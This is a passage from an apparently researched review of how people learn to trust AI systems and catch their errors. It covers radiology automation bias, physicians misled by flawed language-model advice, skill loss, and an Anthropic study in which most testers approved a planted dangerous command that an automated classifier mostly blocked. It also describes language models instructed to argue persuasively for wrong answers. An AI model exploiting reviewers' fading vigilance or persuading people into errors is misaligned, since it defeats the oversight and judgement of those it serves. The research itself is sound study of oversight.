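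In the reversed group, the people who succeeded ended with an average w of −2.15, which means that they had learned to trust the AI less when its confidence was higher. Those who failed ended at 0.01. They had stopped using the AI's confidence but had not learned that its meaning was reversed. The estimated learning rate for w after an AI error was 0.50 for those who succeeded and 0.015 for those who failed. These rates describe the difference more than they explain it, because Li and Steyvers sorted people by their late accuracy and estimated the rates from the same choices. The model matched 75 per cent of individual decisions overall.

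### One system, several kinds of work

The booking company's agent clears logs well but edits network rules less well, so its engineer needs to estimate separately how reliable it is at each task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people form such separate estimates. Its 240 participants each did ten trials of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of questions about pictures, in varying order. The AI was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. In each trial, participants chose whether to use the AI's answer, saw the correct one, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

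The experimenters compared these reports with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. Someone might believe that the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in seven cases out of ten. If the AI then fails, the record becomes seven out of eleven, or 64 per cent, so their estimate should fall by about six points. On average, participants' reported estimates moved about half as far as the rule required.

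That average combines two very different responses. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67 per cent of reports did not change at all after feedback. The reports that did change moved about 95 per cent as far as the rule required. Changes were most common when the outcome clashed with what people had believed.

The reanalysis does not prove that two-thirds of the feedback was wasted. Selecting only the reports that changed is bound to make the response look stronger, and someone whose belief drops by two points may not bother to move a slider. But people who never changed their reports in 30 trials misjudged the AI's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average at the start of a task, and by just as much at the end. The others' average error fell from about 31 points to 21, which is still far from calibrated after ten trials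 with full feedback. A company that asks its reviewers to rate an agent every week should therefore expect many unchanged ratings, and would need to check what the reviewers approve before concluding that they had learned nothing.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with ten points more trust in the AI began the next with three or four points more, although the AI's accuracy on the first task did not predict its accuracy on the second. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational. That is too strict, since a person who knows nothing about how an AI reads pictures might reasonably treat its skill at grammar as weak evidence of its skill with pictures. Still, an engineer who has watched the agent clear a thousand logs is likely to trust it too much at first on network rules.

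### Advice that argues back

Current AI systems also explain and defend their answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for whichever answer they assigned. The adviser established a track record over the first four discussions, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

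In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser persuaded 95 per cent of those for whom it had been right four times, 80 per cent of those for whom it had been right twice, and 61 per cent of those for whom it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but never saw the correct answers. The adviser persuaded 90, 88 and 89 per cent of the same three groups, so its record made no difference without feedback.

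Both experiments used a fifth question that the student was unsure about, which made persuasion easy. The third used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues also assigned feedback at random. About 50 students in each of four groups talked with the AI, and these are the shares who gave up their correct answer:

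| | AI right on the first four questions | AI wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38 and 48 per cent is small enough to be chance. The top row shows that people can learn an adviser's record from four outcomes. Every student in the table then heard a false argument. Feedback made students less likely to believe it from the bad adviser, but more likely to believe it from the good adviser, whose first mistake it was. The good adviser persuaded 67 per cent of those who had seen its record confirmed and 38 per cent of those who had not. An engineer who correctly learns that an agent is nearly always right may likewise be more likely to approve its rare bad command.

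The other 79 per cent of students may have discounted anything this adviser told them, rather than seen through the argument. Another group in the same experiment saw only a one-line answer from the AI, with no reasons. With feedback, 25 per cent switched to the wrong answer if the AI had been right before and 6 per cent if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. A good record made the AI more persuasive even when there was no argument to examine, so much of what students learned from feedback was probably about the source.

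People sometimes noticed false arguments without feedback. In the third experiment, students who received no feedback and disagreed with the AI on the first four questions accepted 81 per cent of its true answers and 48 per cent of its false ones. But those who had resisted the false answers were no more wary on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. Distrust did not always change behaviour. Students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them then took its advice.

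Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage of only about one percentage point against someone who was 50 per cent sure, but about 17 points against someone who was 90 per cent sure. On this evidence, a beginner who is unsure of most answers would have little protection against a fluent false one. The questions were tricky, however, and 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

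### How much depends on feedback

Few other experiments on human–AI decisions could have detected this kind of learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) examined 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Only ten told participants whether the answers had been correct, and none varied this feedback to measure its effect. The typical study was a single session of 30 trials with no practice.

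An earlier analysis of the 74 studies found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Berger and colleagues found that whether people received feedback may explain part of this result. When participants saw the AI's explanations but not the outcomes, the pair did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. When they saw both, the pair did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out which ones come with wrong answers. But the studies differed in many other ways, and feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations. Jones and colleagues used random assignment, so their study is stronger evidence that feedback itself changes how people rely on AI.

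It is harder to establish whether feedback also improves a person's own judgement. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, reanalysed an experiment on learning to diagnose with AI support. People who had received feedback on each case were later more accurate without the AI than people who had received only its advice. The original researchers interpreted this as a transfer of knowledge. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that overall accuracy cannot be used to tell whether people had become better at distinguishing the cases or just more inclined to give one of the answers. A greater inclination towards one answer would help only while the mix of cases stayed the same.

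### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it had proved reliable. In the first experiment, students sided with the adviser that was right half the time in 77 per cent of disagreements on the first question, but in only 54 per cent by the fourth, as they saw it fail. For the adviser that was always right, the figure rose from 80 to 95 per cent, though the high starting point left little room for an increase.

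The fourth experiment compared AI and human advisers. The 263 people they advised were adults recruited online, and all received feedback. People chose the AI's answer in 83 per cent of conversations and the human adviser's in 65 per cent. On first questions where the two sides disagreed, before either adviser had a record, the figures were 83 and 50 per cent. A good record also helped the AI more. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 90 per cent of people after four correct answers and 55 per cent after two. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent.

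The planned test in this experiment found no reliable increase in trust in the AI between the first question and the last. An exploratory comparison that adjusted for how often the AI argued for the truth found an increase from 74 to 90 per cent. A good record may therefore add some trust, but most of the trust was there before the AI had any record.

This comparison does not show that an engineer would believe an agent over a senior colleague. The human advisers were other participants, who argued against their own original answer about half the time and wrote messages a quarter as long as the AI's. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments with the opposite result, in which human expertise influenced people more than algorithmic expertise did. Both results could hold, because the human advisers in this comparison were strangers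 with assigned opinions rather than experts.

Spatola also describes later research in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the system then gave wrong guidance, the people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. His article is a short summary for policymakers and gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it indicates the direction of the effect but little about its size. The finding that 67 per cent followed a previously reliable adviser into an error points the same way.

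### From nine minutes to a working year

Each participant in the dots experiment saw around 25 AI errors in about nine minutes, whereas an engineer at work may wait years to see ten examples of a rare error. The experiment also used a confidence signal so informative that an ideal observer could have correctly judged 97 per cent of answers. Li and Steyvers chose this signal to make learning possible, and they acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder.

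Rare errors also make it hard to judge even a system's overall reliability. Ten trials can reveal that an AI is much worse at grammar than at pictures when its true accuracy is 30 per cent on grammar and 90 per cent on pictures. But a person who has seen 50 correct outputs in a row can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 6 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need to see about 30,000 correct outputs in a row, which would take 600 working days at 50 a day. They would also have to know that all of those outputs were correct. People can therefore quickly learn only a rough ranking, such as that the AI is good at one task and poor at another.

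The stakes were tiny. Li and Steyvers paid one cent for each correct judgement, and in the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, students earned nothing extra for being right. If a mistake could take a business offline, people might check more carefully, or they might defer more because they are afraid of overruling the system. More importantly for decision magnitude, every wrong answer had the same consequence. Participants didn't have to learn that one error was a thousand times worse than another, so these experiments don't measure how long that takes.

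These experiments are also weak evidence about specialist judgement. Li and Steyvers deliberately made the content useless, and Jones and colleagues used puzzles for people with no particular training. In their first experiment, students were right about the fifth question 51 per cent of the time before talking to the AI and 47 per cent afterwards. A new engineer could probably learn in a morning, from seeded commands with immediate answers, that the agent is worse at network rules than at logs. But finding the faulty rule requires knowing what the network is supposed to do. Researchers have tested that kind of knowledge more directly by giving junior and senior radiologists the same flawed AI readings.

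## Experiments on catching wrong and dangerous outputs

Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, which runs from no sign of disease to strong suspicion of cancer and guides follow-up care. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

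| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the society that publishes the journal, reports that beginners did almost as well as the most experienced readers when the suggestion was right. The most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, were right more than twice as often as beginners when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. Beginners were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated the risk, averaging 4.0 on the researchers' index of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced.

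A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could easily overlook this gap. If the system were wrong in one case out of 100 and the radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, beginners would grade 79.1 per cent of mammograms correctly, nearly as many as the most experienced readers, who would grade 81.9 per cent correctly.

The experiment has some weaknesses as a measure of that skill. The most experienced group had only five radiologists. Everyone saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so some of the drop could have occurred because the 12 mammograms were harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that no patient's care depended on the answers and that real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the size of the effect in routine screening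 is unknown.

### How far experience protects

Later experiments consistently show that beginners are easily misled, but their findings on experts conflict. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 fictitious breast cases. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned residents to see either a sound or a false AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step 77 per cent of the time with sound estimates and 45 per cent with false ones. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, scored 91 and 89 per cent respectively.

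*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with commercial software that marks possible aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the software. Where it had marked a healthy vessel, the three beginners were certain that the vessel was healthy in 63 per cent of readings without the software and 23 per cent with it. The figure for the three most experienced radiologists was 63 per cent both with and without it. But beginners found only 69 per cent of the real aneurysms without the software and all of them with it, so a hospital that withheld it from beginners to protect them from false marks would miss aneurysms.

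Senior readers did less well in an experiment led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30 per cent of the AI's suggested grades by one category. When readers saw a shifted grade before making up their own minds, the least experienced pair followed it in 42 per cent of cases and the most experienced pair in 30 per cent. The size of the errors may explain why these experts were misled and the advanced residents were not. The false risk estimates in the residents' experiment differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, which someone who knows the field can spot easily, whereas a grade that is one category off looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

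Pesapane's team then added heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the image that influenced the AI most. With heatmaps, readers followed 18 per cent of the shifted grades overall, down from 36 per cent. But readers saw the heatmaps in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms, so familiarity with the images could explain some of the improvement.

All of these groups are small, and the researchers sorted people by the experience they already had. People who stay in a specialty for 15 years may differ from newcomers in ways other than practice.

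### When the system misses something

When the system fails to mark a cancer, nothing draws the radiologist's attention to it, and long experience seems to offer less protection than it does against false marks. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers examined 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, examined them again with commercial AI software that marks suspicious areas. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. For these 14 cases, median sensitivity (the share of the cancers that a reader found) was 71 per cent without the software and 39 per cent with it.

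The same readers did better with the software on 14 healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked, correctly passing 39 per cent of them with it and 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the software. Only two did with it, although it had put three marks on the image. Those marks had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 per cent, and the low scores may have reassured the readers.

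In both sets of cases, the readers raised fewer concerns when they had the software. They may have needed stronger evidence before raising a concern, rather than having seen less. Eye-tracking offers modest support for their also having looked less. On the cancers that the software had missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6 per cent, while the share of cancers they found fell by almost half. The session with the software always came second, so the readers' standards may also have changed between sessions.

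A tool that labels some of an agent's commands as risky may help the booking company's engineer with those commands, but it may also make the engineer less likely to question a dangerous command that has no label.

### What training in AI literacy does

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested physicians who already knew that AI systems make mistakes. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

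Graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which version the physician had seen. Physicians with sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians with sound recommendations also ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those with the flawed set.

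These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If scores on the other three were unaffected, physicians lost about 28 points on the flawed ones. Consulting the model was also voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants did so. The loss among those who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger.

All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have lost more accuracy. It does show that 20 hours of such training is not enough to make physicians immune to wrong AI advice. Sánchez also describes an earlier experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases, so a course on the weaknesses of AI may address only part of a more general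 readiness to take advice.

Help with the specific case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training also worked through six cases, three of which had errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

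The benchmark figure helps a physician judge the system's record, and the traffic light helps with the current case. Physicians received both together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light also relies on other models for part of the checking, so the physician may miss errors that those models miss.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

An operator who approves a bad output may not have seen anything wrong, or may have had doubts and approved it anyway. Most of these experiments recorded only the final answer, which is the same in both cases. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured the two separately.

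Researchers asked 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants first scored the videos alone. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of the scores shown were false ones planted among the real ones.

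The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and with 10 per cent of the AI's correct scores. These rates correspond to a d' of about 1.1, better than chance but far below Reviewer A's 2.85 in the earlier example. The experts caught larger errors more often, rising from 29 per cent of those that were two points off to 41 per cent at three points and 55 per cent at four.

In Dong and colleagues' study, the experts revised only 21 per cent of their own scores where the AI's score was planted and 17 per cent where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. That does not follow, because the experts gave their own scores before they saw the AI's, so an expert who spotted a planted score was right to leave their own unchanged.

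Only 17 per cent of the revisions in those cases, about 11 of 312 ratings, moved towards the planted score. The experts therefore resisted almost all of the planted errors, including most of those they had failed to flag. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, but it protected Pesapane's radiologists much less. When they saw the AI's grade only after their own first reading, they still moved from a correct grade towards a wrong one in 34 per cent of the altered cases. Those errors were subtler, and nobody had warned the radiologists about them.

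Even experts who give their own judgement before seeing the AI's can catch only the errors they know enough to recognize. One video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system caught the mistake, but all 12 experts, working alone, accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One mentioned not knowing enough biology to judge it.

Other experiments give better evidence that people can notice a problem without acting on it. The early-stage residents in the breast study rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Their median rating was 4 for sound estimates and 3 for false ones, so they sensed some difference. Yet when the estimate was false, they chose the wrong next step more often than the right one. Advanced residents' median ratings were 5 for sound estimates and 1 for false ones. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some students who argued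 with a consistently wrong AI adviser also took its advice while rating it unreliable.

Incentives can also lead people to act on outputs they doubt. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to order further tests on anything the software had marked, even if they did not believe it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. More knowledge of blood vessels would not remove that pressure. Similarly, an engineer may approve a doubtful command if the company praises speed and requires a written justification only for rejections.

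### One dangerous command in a long session

The physicians and teachers in these experiments saw wrong outputs often, but an engineer who approves an agent's commands may see a hundred harmless ones before a bad one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study closer to that situation. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

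Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated classifier, a program that decides which actions to allow or block. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The company reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
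|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier let through, about 5 per cent. As a second line of defence, they would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A person could probably contribute more in a better arrangement, because someone who saw three requests a day instead of 50 an hour might read each one properly.

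Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way. The design raises larger doubts, because the testers were working in an environment set up for the study, with no code or customers of their own to protect. Some may have understood that a command was destructive and approved it because nothing real could break. The study counted any such testers together with those who never read the command. On the other hand, people who know they are being watched tend to take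 more care, so developers might do worse in their ordinary work.

Anthropic's comparison also covers only hit rates. It omits the false-alarm rates needed to calculate d', which are the share of harmless requests that the testers refused and the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default for many users. These limitations do not make it likely that the testers were careful reviewers. Even if half of those who approved the command had knowingly treated it as harmless, more than 40 per cent of all the testers would still have approved it for some other reason.

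### Why attention fades and rare errors slip past

Two older lines of research could explain the drop from 17 to 5 per cent. The first began with radar operators in the Second World War, who missed signals late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one each second. At irregular intervals it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key. Only 12 of the about 1,800 movements in every half-hour were double jumps.

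Observers missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later parts of a two-hour session. The double jumps were no harder to see at the end, so the change must have been in the observers. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is the basis for Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display. Mackworth also found that observers' performance held up much better when they were told whether they had caught each signal. Ground-truth feedback may therefore help people stay attentive as well as teach them what errors look like.

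The second line of research examines how detection depends on how often errors occur, rather than on how long people have been looking. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. When half of the bags contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. They missed 16 per cent when one bag in ten contained a tool, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

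Wolfe and colleagues explained this by how soon people stop looking. Each person settles on a point at which to give up searching a bag and answer "no". If the answer is nearly always "no", giving up sooner saves time and almost never leads to a mistake. When tools were rare, the volunteers answered faster and sometimes stopped searching before they reached the tool.

Professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported that they had slipped mammograms with known diagnoses into the ordinary workload of a screening service over several months. Cancers were rare in that workload, and the radiologists missed about 30 per cent of the added ones. When radiologists read the same mammograms as a separate batch, in which half the cases were cancers, they missed about 12 per cent.

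By the fiftieth request, Anthropic's testers had been working for some time and had seen 50 harmless commands in a row. Fatigue and a reasonable expectation that the next command would also be harmless would both lower the refusal rate, and the study's results don't show how much each contributed. A break should restore a tired engineer's attention, but it won't change the expectations of an engineer who has learned that bad commands hardly ever occur. For that engineer, a company would have to make errors more common, for example by deliberately inserting some.

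The rare-target effect also matters for interpreting the medical experiments. Critics reasonably object that the AI in those experiments was wrong far too often: in 30 per cent of cases for Dratsch and Pesapane, and in half for the physicians with AI training. A better system would mislead people less often because it would make fewer errors. But people might catch a smaller share of those errors than they did in the experiments, because readers who see a wrong suggestion once a year, rather than every few minutes, have little reason or opportunity to become suspicious.

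### Whether people look harder when more is at stake

An operator with limited time should spend more of it on decisions that could do more damage. Suppose a proper check takes $20 worth of an engineer's time and always reveals an error. A log command that would cost $50 if it were wrong is worth checking only if the chance of error is above 40 per cent, while a database command that would cost $500,000 is worth checking if that chance is above 1 in 25,000. An engineer who followed this rule would approve most log commands without checking them and check almost every database command, however good the agent's record.

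A researcher could test whether people do this by showing engineers the same faulty command, telling half that it would run on a test copy and half that it would run on the live customer database, and comparing how long each group looked at it and what they decided. The researcher would also have to show harmless commands with the same two labels. Otherwise, engineers who rejected everything on the live database out of fear would seem better at spotting faults.

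None of these experiments made that comparison. Anthropic planted only clearly dangerous commands, without any that were wrong but trivial. The result is still discouraging, because 86 per cent of testers approved commands when the high stakes should have been clear from the text. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice relies on people paying more attention when they know a change is important, which the study did not test.

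EduPanel's experts caught more of the larger errors, but a score that is four points off is easier to spot than one that is two points off, and the consequences are no worse. In a command, a single mistyped character can be hard to spot and still delete the wrong database. In the aneurysm study, readers overwhelmingly agreed that missing an aneurysm was worse than raising a false alarm. Yet many of these readers worried little about what the software might miss and assumed that its makers had tuned it to catch nearly everything.

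The study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of stakes. Its 15 cases were split evenly between benign, intermediate and malignant. Underestimating a cancer could delay treatment, while overestimating a benign lump might lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If higher stakes made people more careful, residents should have resisted false estimates best in the malignant cases.

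| Early-stage residents choosing the right next step | Sound AI estimate | False AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign cases | 76% | 48% |
| Intermediate cases | 64% | 40% |
| Malignant cases | 92% | 48% |

When the estimates were false, the residents were right about equally often on benign and malignant cases, and the fall in accuracy was steepest for malignant cases. In a statistical model covering all 20 residents, the type of case made no significant difference to how often they followed a false estimate, but their level of training made a large one. Each percentage in the table comes from only about 25 answers, so a moderate effect of stakes could have gone undetected.

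The residents could not have known in advance which cases had the highest stakes, because working that out was part of the task. In a malignant case, the false estimate showed a low risk, so it understated the stakes as well as pointing to the wrong diagnosis. A resident who believed it had no reason to look harder. The booking company's engineer would be in the same position if an agent described a live database as a test copy. Asking people to take more care with important decisions helps only if they can identify those decisions without relying on the system's description. The advanced residents could do this from the written findings, and chose the right next step in 96 per cent of the malignant cases with false estimates.

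## Experiments on whether beginners gain skill while AI does the work

The advanced residents could judge the malignant cases because they knew how to read the findings themselves. A beginner who works with an AI system from the start has to learn to do this while the system supplies the answers. Researchers have begun to test whether this leads to never-skilling, mostly in experiments lasting about an hour.

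A trainee may do good work with the tool, do good work after losing it, or notice when the tool is wrong, but none of these abilities guarantees the others. After a year with the agent, the booking company's engineer might deliver sound database changes every week but be unable to write one alone, and might or might not notice when the agent picks the wrong table. Oversight depends on noticing such errors, but few of the experiments measured whether trainees could.

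### Learning a programming library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. The researchers randomly gave half of them a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the concepts behind Trio, could read code and could find errors in it.

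According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, developers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The difference is about 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin also give it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Developers with the assistant were not detectably faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

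The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which come closest to an overseer's job, and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, but they plausibly attribute it to developers without AI running into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one for developers with AI. Some of these errors, such as starting an operation and never waiting for its result, forced people to work out how Trio behaves.

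Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to Trio but not to programming. The gap appeared at every level of experience, so an experienced programmer who uses AI to work with unfamiliar software may also fail to learn it. The experiment is weaker evidence about people who are still learning to program.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

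| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
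| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 developers in the bottom three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as people without AI, while the 12 in the top three rows averaged about 33 per cent. Effort alone doesn't explain the difference, since the people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took longest and learned least. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

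An engineer who only approves an agent's work does even less than someone who pastes in code from a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, but they did not test one. In their first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent did so in the second pilot, despite a stricter warning. A company that tells its trainees to practise by hand may also find that some of them use AI.

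### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether AI makes people less willing to keep going. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In two of them, people worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

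| Final three problems, without AI | Solved by people who had used AI | Solved by people who had not | Skipped by people who had used AI | Skipped by people who had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with GPT-5 could solve three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people before giving anyone AI, and the gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

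Skipping problems explains only part of the lower scores. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79 per cent of the problems they attempted, compared with 83 per cent for the others. But the participants were adults who had learned fractions at school, so the experiments show how a few minutes of copying affects effort and accuracy, and do not show that AI use prevents a skill from forming.

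In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. Another 37 people had access to the AI but said they had not used it. They solved 89 per cent, although they had practised in much the same way as the group without AI, so their lead probably reflects differences that existed before the experiment. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints, so their score is not good evidence that hints help.

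Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used score deductions to influence how much people used AI. They had 124 adults solve puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. During the middle 20 minutes, one group had no AI, while the other two could learn an object's position from AI in exchange for a small or slightly larger deduction from their score. Wu and colleagues then tested everyone without AI. Compared with the start, the group that had no access correctly placed 1.95 more objects a minute, the group with the larger deduction 1.66 more, and the group with the smaller deduction 1.32 more. This order is consistent with AI hindering learning, but the differences could be due to chance. By the end, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group with the smaller deduction took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared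 with 92 for the group that had never had AI.

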